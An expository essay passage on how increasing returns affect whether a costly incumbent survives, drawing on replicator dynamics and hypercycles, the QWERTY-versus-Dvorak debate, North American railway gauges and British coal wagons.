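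In a model where platforms' quality varies widely and at random from period to period, the lead can change hands. More patient owners increase the advantage of the platform with the higher average quality, which can sometimes win even in periods when its quality is lower. A permanent overhead lowers the incumbent's average, so the incumbent should lose more often as owners become more patient.

All these results assume that a single defeat moves everyone's expectations to the new winner. Ma (2026), in *Focality Dynamics and Platform Competition*, lets expectations change gradually. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far users expect others to choose the incumbent, and each period that the incumbent loses multiplies this number by ρ. For an incumbent that starts at 1, Ma's results imply that the largest survivable cost is

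c = 10(1 − 2δ + δρ)/(1 − δρ),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With ρ = 0, this matches the limit for long contests with a known end.

| Persistence of expectations, ρ | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.3 |

An incumbent with a substantial overhead can survive a patient rival only if expectations hardly react to a defeat. When expectations are that persistent, the rival's owner also spends less on subsidies and gives up sooner. Brand recognition might protect the incumbent further by making people slower to lose faith in it than in its rival. But if both owners can pay for marketing that shifts expectations or makes them more persistent, Ma finds that the owner of the better platform always has the stronger incentive to do so.

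## Do increasing returns slow selection down or speed it up?

Buyers' expectations and owners' subsidies decided the contests in the last section, but selection can happen without either. Chemists and biologists studying the origin of life worked out exactly how increasing returns change selection in models where the competitors are molecules that copy themselves.

Suppose a competitor of size N grows by k·Nᵖ per unit of time, where k is its efficiency and p describes how growth depends on size. If p = 1, a competitor twice as large grows by twice as much, so percentage growth is the same at every size and growth is exponential. Larger competitors have higher percentage growth if p is above 1, which is called increasing returns, and lower percentage growth if p is below 1.

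*The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) applies the same equation to bank interest. At an interest rate of 5% and p = 1, every account grows by 5% a year. With p = 1.1, a €1,000 account would initially earn about 10% a year and a €1 billion account about 40%. With p = 0.9, the small account would initially earn 2.5% and the large one 0.6%.

Now let an incumbent with a value overhead of c compete with a lean rival. Choose units so that the rival's efficiency is 1, and hold the total size at 1, so that the sizes I and R are also market shares. Then

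dI/dt = (1 − c)Iᵖ − φI

dR/dt = Rᵖ − φR,

where φ is a rate of loss that adjusts to keep the total constant. Both competitors lose the same fraction of their size, so φ drops out when we compare them:

d ln(R/I)/dt = Rᵖ⁻¹ − (1 − c)Iᵖ⁻¹.

At p = 1 the right-hand side is c, the exponential baseline. This assumes a constant total, but Schuster proves in *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution* that a changing total affects only the speed of such a contest, not its course, provided the total neither vanishes nor becomes infinite. At p = 2, a contest in a market twice as large runs twice as fast.

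### Coexistence, the fittest and the first

The two competitors are in balance when their growth rates are equal, which happens at

I/R = (1 − c)^(1/(1 − p)).

If p is below 1, a competitor that exceeds its share at this balance point grows more slowly than the other and falls back. With c = 5% and p = ½, the incumbent ends up with 47.4% of the market from any starting share. Even a very inefficient competitor survives. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate that a molecule with a tenth of another's efficiency would end up a hundredth as common.

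In 1986 von Kiedrowski observed this kind of growth in a piece of DNA six bases long that helped assemble copies of itself from two shorter pieces. Each new copy tended to stick to the original, and a stuck pair could not copy anything, so growth followed the square root of the concentration. Three years later, Eörs Szathmáry and a colleague realized that such molecules would coexist instead of driving each other out. Karev and Koonin (2013) show in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* that, with any number of competitors, each one's final share is proportional to k^(1/(1 − p)).

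The costly incumbent's final share shrinks as p approaches 1, from 37.5% at p = 0.9 to 0.6% at p = 0.99. At p = 1 no balance point remains, and the more efficient competitor takes the whole market from any starting share.

If p is above 1, there is again a balance point, but it is unstable because a competitor slightly above its balanced share grows faster than the other and moves further above it. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith described the three outcomes as survival of everybody (p below 1), of the fittest (p = 1) and of the common (p above 1). Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, call the last one "survival of the first". A late entrant can still win if it is large enough, so the outcome strictly depends on size rather than age.

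### The hypercycle

The best-known theory with p above 1 is the hypercycle, which the chemist Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971 and developed with Peter Schuster. It addresses a problem about early life. Molecules that copy themselves make errors, and the longer the molecule, the more errors in each copy. According to *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016), a molecule copied without enzymes could reach only about 100 bases before errors destroyed its information. That is probably too short to encode the machinery for more accurate copying.

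Eigen's solution was to divide the information among several short molecules arranged in a ring. Each molecule copies itself and helps the next one copy, and the last helps the first. Each new copy requires two molecules to meet, so doubling the concentration of the whole ring makes copying four times as fast, which means p = 2 in the simplest version.

If several hypercycles formed at about the same time and in similar amounts, the most efficient would soon win. After that, a new hypercycle would be very unlikely to replace it, even with a much higher k, because the newcomer would start out rare. Eigen and Schuster call this "once-for-ever" selection. At p = 2, a newcomer with 1% of the total has to be more than 99 times as efficient as a competitor with the other 99% to replace it, and a newcomer with 0.1% has to be more than 999 times as efficient. With weaker increasing returns, at p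 = 1.1, the newcomer with 1% needs to be only 58% more efficient.

Once-for-ever selection could explain why living things share a genetic code and why their molecules have one handedness. Mirror-image molecules are equally efficient, so whichever was more common at the start would have won. But nobody had made a hypercycle in a laboratory when Szostak and colleagues wrote. In a 2012 experiment, RNA fragments cooperated to copy each other, but they did not form a hypercycle. The mathematics of p = 2 is therefore better established than the hypercycle, its most famous application.

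Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry point out that Arthur's increasing returns also lead to survival of the common. How much protection an incumbent gets depends heavily on p, which neither they nor Arthur measured for a real market.

### How far ahead a costly incumbent has to be

When p is above 1, the incumbent wins if its size relative to the rival's is greater than the balance point, that is, if

I/R > (1 − c)^(−1/(p − 1)).

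The table gives the market share it needs against a single rival.

| p | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| 1.5 | 50.5% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| 1.1 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| 1.01 | 73.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9999% |

With strong increasing returns, a small lead in market share makes up for a large overhead. At p = 1.01, returns are still increasing, but an incumbent with a 5% overhead needs almost the entire market to be protected. So knowing that a market has increasing returns isn't enough to tell whether a costly incumbent is safe.

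Under the same condition, the largest overhead that a given lead can offset is 1 − (R/I)ᵖ⁻¹. An incumbent with 90% of the market could survive an overhead of up to 89% at p = 2, about 20% at p = 1.1 and about 2% at p = 1.01.

An incumbent can win without a majority, because the condition compares it with one rival at a time. Suppose it has 40% of the market and c = 5%, and three lean rivals have 20% each. At p = 2, its percentage growth is proportional to 0.95 × 40 = 38, compared with 20 for each rival, so it wins.

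Schuster and Stadler (2007) note in *Early Replicons* that the most efficient competitor wins from the widest range of starting positions. But its advantage can be slight. If all starting shares were equally likely, a competitor with an overhead of 5% would win 48.7% of the time at p = 2, 37.5% of the time at p = 1.1 and never at p = 1.

### How long the contest takes

If both competitors start with half the market and c = 5%, the lean rival is above the threshold at any p, so it wins. The table below gives the time it takes to reach 99% of the market in this case. Time is scaled so that a lean competitor holding the whole market would grow at a rate of 1 before losses.

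| p | Time for the rival to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92 |
| 1.01 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 11 |

Selection is much faster with increasing returns because the difference in growth rates widens as the rival pulls ahead. Under exponential growth, the difference stays at 0.05. At p = 2, it starts at 0.025, because each competitor has half the market and so grows at about half speed. It passes 0.05 after about one and a half time units, then reaches 0.22 when the rival has 60% of the market and about 0.8 when it has 90%.

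Increasing returns also make the timing less sensitive to the size of the overhead. Under exponential growth, cutting the overhead from 5% to 0.1% makes the contest fifty times as long, or about 4,600 time units. At p = 2, the same cut lengthens it only from 11 to 18. If the two competitors start exactly level, a tiny overhead can therefore eliminate the one that carries it almost as quickly as a moderate overhead would.

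They rarely would, and a small lead is enough to reverse the result. With c = 5%, the winner and the time it takes to reach 99% are:

| Incumbent's starting share | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rival, 92 | Rival, 11 |
| 51% | Rival, 93 | Rival, 14 |
| 52% | Rival, 94 | Incumbent, 12 |
| 60% | Rival, 100 | Incumbent, 7 |
| 90% | Rival, 136 | Incumbent, 3 |

Increasing returns speed up selection, but they make it favor size much more than efficiency. At p = 2, an incumbent that starts with a 60% share eliminates its rival in 7 time units, whereas under exponential growth the rival would eliminate the incumbent in 100. Raising the incumbent's starting share from 51% to 52% delays its defeat by less than one time unit under exponential growth, but at p = 2 the same increase lets the incumbent win.

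Increasing returns also remove one of the usual reasons to expect selection to raise average efficiency. Under exponential growth, average efficiency always rises, at a rate equal to the variance in efficiency among competitors. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) derives this as the simplest form of a theorem by geneticist Ronald Fisher. Under increasing returns with p = 2 and an incumbent that starts at 60%, average efficiency falls from 0.97 to 0.95 as the incumbent takes over.

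Random events matter mainly at the beginning. In one family of models, customers arrive one at a time, and the chance that a newcomer picks a product is proportional to its number of existing customers raised to the power p. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes work showing that if two products are equally good and p is above 1, one of them eventually gets all but a negligible fraction of the customers. Early luck can decide which one, as in Arthur's model. But *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* proves that in a large enough market, a product with 52% of the customers will almost certainly never fall back to 51%.

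When the products differ in quality and feedback is strong, chance still decides the winner, with odds that depend on quality and the starting numbers. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows that the better product is certain to win eventually if feedback is at most slightly stronger than proportional.

### Saturation and crowding

The value of p usually varies with size. In a more realistic copying reaction that Schuster and Stadler describe, p ranges from 2 to ⅔ depending on the total concentration of molecules. The same competitors could therefore be in a winner-take-all contest at one concentration and coexist at another.

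Returns in a market may also level off, as they can in Arthur's model. Suppose p = 2 and c = 5%, but a competitor's growth rate stops rising once it has 20% of the market. An incumbent above that share grows at 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 before losses, and a rival with 19% of the market matches it. The incumbent now needs 81% of the market to be safe, instead of 51.3%.

If returns level off at a fixed number of users, the incumbent also becomes more vulnerable as the market grows. After a tenfold expansion, the same number of users is 2% of the market, and a rival with a little over 1.9% can overtake the incumbent. From then on the contest is close to exponential, and the difference in growth rates is c times the level at which returns stopped rising.

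The location of competitors also matters. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that copy each other when they are neighbors on a grid. If the molecules mixed freely, p would be 2. Growth was indeed faster than exponential when copying was slow. When copying was fast, the molecules formed a solid cluster, and only those near its edge had room to make copies. Their number grew with the square of time on a flat grid and with the cube of time in three dimensions, so p was ½ and ⅔, respectively. A business that expands mainly at the edges of its territory might face a similar limit, although it gains from size everywhere else.

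Crowding of this kind would help a costly competitor survive, but not in every case. When p is below 1, a competitor's percentage growth rate in the simple equation rises without limit as its numbers approach zero, so no competitor can die out. Schuster and Stadler object that this is unrealistic, because molecules too sparse to stick together grow exponentially, at a limited rate, so an inefficient kind can disappear.

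Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, explicitly modeled how molecules stick together and separate, and likewise found definite limits on how many kinds can coexist. They then added a kind whose free strands do not stick together, so that it grows exponentially. As the total concentration rose, this kind accounted for all of the increase, even if it copied more slowly than the others. A competitor can thus come to dominate its rivals without being more efficient, if it avoids the limits on their growth.

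### Separate niches and shared returns

The calculations so far also assume a single market in which each competitor benefits only from its own size. If a market consists of separate niches, the outcome is decided separately in each. An incumbent with 60% of the total market might have 90% of one niche and 30% of another, equally large niche. At p = 2 and c = 5%, it would win the first and lose the second, although its overall share is well above the threshold.

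Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, show that selection depends on whether a molecule's growth is slowed by the numbers of its own kind or by the total number of molecules. If each kind sticks only to itself, a rare kind has an advantage and can survive. If all kinds stick to each other equally, crowding slows them all by the same proportion, so being rare gives no advantage and the most efficient kind wins.

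The argument also applies to increasing returns. If both competitors benefit from the size of the whole market, as when their products are fully compatible or everyone learns from everyone else's experience, the incumbent's lead gives it no growth advantage. At p = 2, the logarithm of R/I then rises at a rate of c times the total market size. When that size is 1, this is the exponential baseline. If the market grows, the lean rival wins sooner than it would have without increasing returns.

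An entrant can also avoid starting small if it is already large in a neighboring market and can bring its customers, suppliers or experience with it. At p = 2, a lean entrant 96% as large as the incumbent would win if the incumbent had an overhead of 5%. In the earlier example, the three rivals with 20% each would lose separately to the incumbent with 40%, but they would win if they merged or made their products work together.

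Copying the leader works similarly. Suppose p = 2, c = 5%, and the rival can get some of the benefits of the incumbent's size, for instance by imitating techniques the incumbent took years to develop. If the rival gets half of those benefits, the market share the incumbent needs for protection rises from 51.3% to 69%. If the rival gets 90%, the incumbent needs just over 95%. At 95%, no market share is large enough to protect the incumbent, because its remaining advantage from size is no larger than its overhead.

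## Did the QWERTY keyboard survive although it was inferior?

In the models so far, an incumbent with a large enough lead can outlast a better rival. The real case economists have argued about most is the standard typewriter keyboard, named QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the market had settled on "the wrong system" and could not switch. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative".

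People who called QWERTY inferior were mainly comparing it with the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. It has the vowels under the left hand on the middle row and common consonants under the right. More than ten years after its invention, Time reported that most typewriter makers offered it but had sold only 1,000 typewriters with it.

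The dispute mixes up three claims that could each be true without the others: that QWERTY was a poor choice at first, that it is worse than Dvorak now, and that switching would be worthwhile.

### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal typebars swung up to strike the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a bar stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and typists didn't find out until they lifted the carriage. Sholes started with the letters in alphabetical order and spent six years rearranging them to reduce the jams. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the final changes. They moved R into the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

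QWERTY's success was far from certain. A QWERTY typewriter cost $125, and the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Competitors were building machines that had no typebars and so could not jam in the same way. Some of these had a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

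David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington keyboard from the beginning. Touch typists have to memorize a layout, and David thinks three conditions then locked the market in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was useful to an office only if typists knew its keyboard, and a typist's training was useful only if offices had matching machines.
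- **Economies of scale.** Each QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more attractive, and each trained typist made the machines more attractive, so the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread.
- **Near-irreversible investment.** A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a typist could not cheaply relearn, so the machines adapted to the typists.

The first two conditions together produce a network effect, and the third is a switching cost. Employers might have broken this cycle by retraining their staff, but David argues that they had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another job.

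### Was QWERTY a poor choice at first?

Sholes designed QWERTY to let people type quickly without jams, which happened mostly when a typist struck two neighboring typebars in rapid succession. Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, confirmed this cause by repeated trials on an 1896 Remington. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reject as a myth the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, because speed was critical to selling early typewriters.

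Sholes's original machine had a ring of 44 typebars. Numerals and punctuation could separate some of the 26 letters, but others had to be next to each other. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that neighboring letters in the ring of a QWERTY machine are nearly always ones that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V. He counted how often neighboring letters would occur together when typing *A Tale of Two Cities* with each of three layouts.

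| Layout | Neighboring pairs in the novel | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | One in 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | One in 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | One in 14 words |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dvorak because it keeps the linkage between keys and typebars that Sholes devised for QWERTY. An engineer building a Dvorak machine in 1873 could have connected them differently. Even so, one risky pair in 860 words is hard to improve on, and Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit.

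Galbraith and Kay searched about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers for the partners' views on the layout and found only a few minor references to it. In November 1872 Densmore wrote to his stepson that he was already getting used to the new keyboard and that the change made "little or no difference", though it was better to have all the machines alike. Galbraith and Kay think the partners were probably protecting a trade secret. The partners may also have written little about the layout because they thought it unimportant, as Densmore's letter suggests.

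Kay's result fits David's account better than it may seem, because David also describes QWERTY as a remedy for jamming. He asks why the layout outlived the mechanism that jammed. Its advantage in preventing jams was disappearing by the 1890s, just as it was becoming the standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that QWERTY won this later contest on merit too. Popular histories attribute its victory to one typing competition in Cincinnati in 1888, when Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, beat a man who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. *Typing Errors*, a version of Liebowitz and Margolis's case in the magazine *Reason*, describes many other contests reported in newspapers in 1888 and 1889. McGurrin won one in New York a few weeks later with 95.8 words per minute, but the next two typists managed 95.2 and 93.8. The following February, Thomas Osborne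 typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded on the same make of machine. These results can't settle which keyboard was faster, because the typists and occasions differed, but they show that people could learn to touch-type on a layout other than QWERTY.

Puffert points out that David's explanation depended on independent typing schools and manuals teaching touch typing first for QWERTY, not on a single contest. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, and that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923. They give no evidence that the rivals offered such training while QWERTY was pulling ahead.

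QWERTY may have won because it was good or because more teachers taught it. Little evidence suggests that it was a poor choice for the machines of the 1870s. David's candidate for a better keyboard in the 1890s is the Ideal. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, objects that scholars who make a similar argument about a French "Ideal" layout have no evidence that that layout was better.

### Is it worse than Dvorak?

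David cited an Apple advertisement claiming that Dvorak "lets you type 20-40% faster" and US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had reportedly shown that retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis could not find the Navy report in the Library of Congress, the National Archives or the Navy's own library. They finally got a copy from an organization called Dvorak International.

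In the 1944 trials, 14 Navy typists practiced on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists trained further on QWERTY, and their average speed rose by only 28% from 29 words per minute.

Liebowitz and Margolis found several reasons to distrust the Navy's comparison of Dvorak and QWERTY typists. The Navy did not explain in its report how it chose either group. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard, so practice on any keyboard might have helped them a lot. There are no ability scores for the QWERTY group.

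The experimenters also calculated the two gains differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared each typist's first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had scored zero at the start. Improvement during the first four tests therefore raised the QWERTY group's starting score. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this method alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. The Dvorak group would still have the larger gain in words per minute after a correction, but the groups were not comparable to begin with.

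Dvorak also had a personal interest in the result. He owned the patent, had received at least $130,000 for earlier keyboard studies, and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 trials himself. Dvorak's 1936 book had similar weaknesses. It compared seventh- and eighth-graders who learned his keyboard at a University of Chicago school with students who learned QWERTY in ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests.

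Strong ran a better-controlled trial, reported in the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill received the same instruction on the standard keyboard. The QWERTY group improved faster. Lewin reports in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001) that Strong concluded Dvorak retraining would never "be able to amortize its costs". Lewin adds that Liebowitz and Margolis consider the study imperfect but too important to ignore.

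Each group had ten people, so one or two unusual typists could have affected the result. Because all the participants already knew QWERTY, the trial is much more relevant to whether an office should retrain its staff than to which keyboard a beginner should learn.

Smaller trials gave similar results. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had recovered at most 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither study gave a second group the same amount of extra QWERTY practice, so even the 2.6% gain may not be due to the keyboard.

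Researchers can avoid the problem of old habits by calculating how fast an expert would type on each layout. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) ran a computer simulation of a skilled typist's hands and fingers. It typed about 56 words per minute on QWERTY and 58 on Dvorak, a difference of 5.4% before the speeds were rounded. They also report two estimates of Dvorak's advantage based on measured times between keystrokes, 2.6% by Robert Kinkead and 11% by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell.

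Dvorak's arrangement is better in some respects. Excluding the space bar, 67% of keystrokes in the simulation fell on its home row, compared with about 32% on QWERTY, and the two hands shared the work more evenly. But typing is also faster when the hands alternate, and QWERTY does fairly well at this. Kinkead calculated that eliminating the Return key, as text-editing software can, would save at least 7%, more than he expected from switching to Dvorak.

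A speed advantage of g for Dvorak gives QWERTY an overhead, c, of g/(1 + g).

| Estimate | Dvorak's speed advantage | QWERTY's overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkead | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Norman and Fisher | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Card, Moran and Newell | 11% | 9.9% |
| Apple's advertisement | 20–40% | 17–29% |

The evidence is consistent with an overhead of anywhere from zero to about 10%, and 5% or less seems most likely. There is no good evidence for the figures in the advertisement.

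These percentages apply only to typing itself. Langlois argues that speed mattered most when offices had typing pools, where people copied other people's words all day. Most people now compose at the keyboard, and thinking of what to write takes longer than typing it. If someone spends a fifth of the working day pressing keys, a keyboard that makes typing take 5% longer reduces the day's output by about 1%.

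### Would switching pay?

Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours, that the typist gets no useful work done in that time, and that typing is 5% faster afterward. Each hour on Dvorak then produces an extra three minutes' worth of work, so the typist needs 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. That takes 16 months for someone who types six hours a day, 250 days a year, and eight years for someone who types one hour a day. If the advantage is only 2.6%, these times rise to about two and a half years and more than fifteen years. They would be longer still if the typist could have become faster by spending the same 100 hours practicing on QWERTY, as Strong's control group did.

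Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would recover its investment at least 23 times in a year. They find it hard to believe that companies with large typing pools would all have missed this. The economist Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this test circular because it concludes that markets cannot fail by assuming they would correct any failure. He is right that one firm's decision can't show which keyboard would be best if everyone had learned it from the start. But a firm that size owns its machines and can retrain its whole staff together, so it avoids much of the coordination problem that keeps individuals on QWERTY.

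The failure of large employers to switch is good evidence against a very large advantage, but not against one of 5%. Under the same assumptions, retraining 3,000 typists would use up 200 typist-years of work. With an advantage of 5%, the company would gain 150 typist-years a year, so it would lose money on anyone who left within 16 months, and their replacement would usually know only QWERTY. With an advantage of 40%, the company would make up the lost work in about two months.

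Retraining costs alone can't explain why QWERTY has lasted for generations, because beginners have no old habits to unlearn and replace all the existing typists within a few decades. In the typewriter era, a beginner who learned Dvorak would have struggled to find an office with Dvorak machines. Computers removed most of this obstacle. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and later computers can do the same in software. Yet Liebowitz and Margolis observed in 1996 that few users had changed.

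Beginners may learn the layout printed on the keys and known to their teachers. If another layout had only a 5% advantage, they would have little reason to look for it. Galbraith and Kay also look for explanations other than path dependence for QWERTY's survival, including the "rollover" technique of modern typists, who press one key before releasing the previous one.

Switching to Dvorak would probably not be worthwhile for most people who already type on QWERTY, but learning it might be for a beginner who expects to type all day for years, if Dvorak's small advantage is real.

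### Three degrees of path dependence

As in their criticism of Arthur's model, Liebowitz and Margolis blame the market only for errors that somebody could have avoided at a worthwhile cost. *An Overview of Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1997) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. The right-hand column of the table applies each to the keyboard.

| Degree | Meaning | What it would mean for QWERTY |
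|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists but does no harm | QWERTY is as good as any other layout |
| Second | People come to regret the choice, but could not have known better when they made it | QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, which nobody had invented when QWERTY won |
| Third | A better outcome was known and achievable at a worthwhile cost, but people did not reach it | Typists could have moved to a better layout with a net gain, but stayed with QWERTY |

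They therefore count only the third degree as market failure, and call such an error "remediable", a term from the economist Oliver Williamson. In their view, David made a third-degree claim when he repeated the Navy's ten-day figure and blamed "decentralized decision making" for keeping people on the wrong keyboard.

Langlois explains that this standard requires some other institution, such as a government agency or an industry committee, that could have chosen better with what people knew at the time. It isn't enough that some people then knew of a better keyboard. By this test, the choice of QWERTY over Dvorak in the 1890s cannot be a market failure. Staying with QWERTY after the 1930s could be one, but only if the gains from changing exceeded the costs.

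David considers this standard too narrow. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake free of its history, and treats inefficiency as a separate matter. His 1999 reply sets out what a historian has to show. Several paths must have been open, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common outcome. The choice among them must also have been made with little regard for the consequences that later mattered. To prove market failure, the historian must also show that increasing returns kept prices from guiding people to the best path. David also asks why his critics need not prove that the losses are small, when they expect him to prove that they are large.

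David has a good case on the definition, since QWERTY's dominance could be path dependent even if Dvorak were no faster. But his 1985 article called QWERTY the wrong system and relied on the Navy's figures, so his critics were responding to claims he had made. For keyboards, at least, the ergonomic studies also provide a rough estimate of the size of any inefficiency, whoever has the burden of proof.

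The argument has lasted partly because of its political implications. Paul Krugman wrote, "In QWERTY worlds, markets can't be trusted", while Liebowitz and Margolis warned that the story was encouraging needless government intervention. In 2013, Arthur said that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy.

### The overhead QWERTY has survived

To judge whether a costly incumbent can survive, the claim that matters most is that QWERTY is worse than its rivals today, because how much worse it is measures the handicap it has survived. Whether the market is to blame matters much less, since the incumbent keeps its place either way.

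If QWERTY's overhead, c, is about 5%, then increasing returns did protect it from Dvorak. Without them, a rival with that advantage should gain ground steadily even from a very small start, and Dvorak had not done so after sixty years. If c is close to zero, QWERTY needed no protection. In either case, its history does not show that an incumbent can survive an overhead of 20% or more.

QWERTY suited its first machines, and any disadvantage appeared only after typewriters changed and somebody designed a better layout. By contrast, an incumbent whose values put it at a disadvantage from the beginning would have to build its lead in spite of them. The keyboard may also be an unusually favorable case for lasting lock-in. David notes that it settled into its present form long ago and that the system around it still exists, whereas most technologies are disrupted more often.

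## Did other inferior technologies last, and what displaced them?

QWERTY has lasted, but it is at most slightly less efficient than rival keyboard layouts. Economists have studied several other technologies that seemed to last despite better alternatives. For each one, it matters whether it really was worse, by how much, how long it lasted and what displaced it.

### Railway gauges

Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches is probably a little too narrow. Puffert (2000) reports in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* that most railway engineers today would find a broader gauge slightly better. A broader gauge could easily have become the world's standard, since Stephenson's main rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the model for many early lines, planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

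Some American engineers who visited that railway concluded only that the rails should be about five feet apart, rather than copying its exact gauge. The first American lines used four gauges within three and a half inches of each other. In Ohio, the promoters of one railroad bought a locomotive from a canceled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit. Later lines connected to theirs, and the railroad's gauge of 4 feet 10 inches spread through most of the state.

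By the 1860s, North America had nine gauge regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18% of the continent's track without meeting a different gauge. The mix of gauges cost the railroads much more than the width of any one gauge did. At many borders, steam hoists lifted each car so that workers could change its wheels. The mismatched cars then had to run slowly because they could tip over on curves.

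The South was the last large region to hold out, and about three quarters of its track had a gauge of 5 feet. A railroad in the interior would lose by converting alone. One on the edge of the region would gain little, because the break in gauge would only move to the other end of its line. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how a cartel solved this problem. Nearly all the major carriers in the region belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which existed to fix freight rates. Its railroads agreed to convert together, and over 36 hours in 1886 their crews moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track compatible with the standard gauge rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

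The conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. One railroad spent about 1.6 times its annual direct costs from breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. The cartel gave its members a place to agree on a date, and its fixed prices let them keep the gains. On the shortest route Gross studied, rail traffic rose by about 50% and steamship traffic fell by about 30%. Freight rates did not fall, and total shipments did not grow noticeably faster on the routes that benefited most.

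If most engineers are right about broader track, the South gave up a slightly better gauge to join a larger network with a slightly worse one. Coordination strengthened the inferior incumbent here, though it usually helps a better rival. The incumbent also benefited from payments and from third rails that let a line carry trains of both gauges. When a Canadian line laid a third rail for the trains of two American standard-gauge railroads it ran between, those railroads paid much of the cost. The Erie Railroad, whose rails were 6 feet apart, also added a third rail to its main line, which let more than 20 companies on its branches convert at their own pace.

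By 1890, a train starting from an average point on the continent's network could reach 90% of it. Stephenson's gauge has led for nearly two centuries despite a small overhead, and nothing seems likely to replace it soon. Spain has kept a different gauge from France because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

### Britain's small coal wagons

British coal wagons are better evidence that a large overhead can last. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915, but the railways used them until after the Second World War. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimates that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The old system therefore did only 44% as much work per pound, an overhead of 56%. Replacing it would have earned society a return of about 24%.

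Buying better wagons would have saved the railways little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old ones, many of which belonged to the coal mines. The law required railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. After the government nationalized both the railways and the mines, the old wagons were quickly replaced.

Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they let coal users take small deliveries and avoid the cost of road transport. But Scott found that few users benefited in this way. His estimate includes savings from changing who owned and controlled the wagons, so it overstates the disadvantage of the wagons themselves. Increasing returns were only part of what protected the wagons, since the law made a coordinated change more expensive for the railways than for society.

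### Video recorders, reactors and cars

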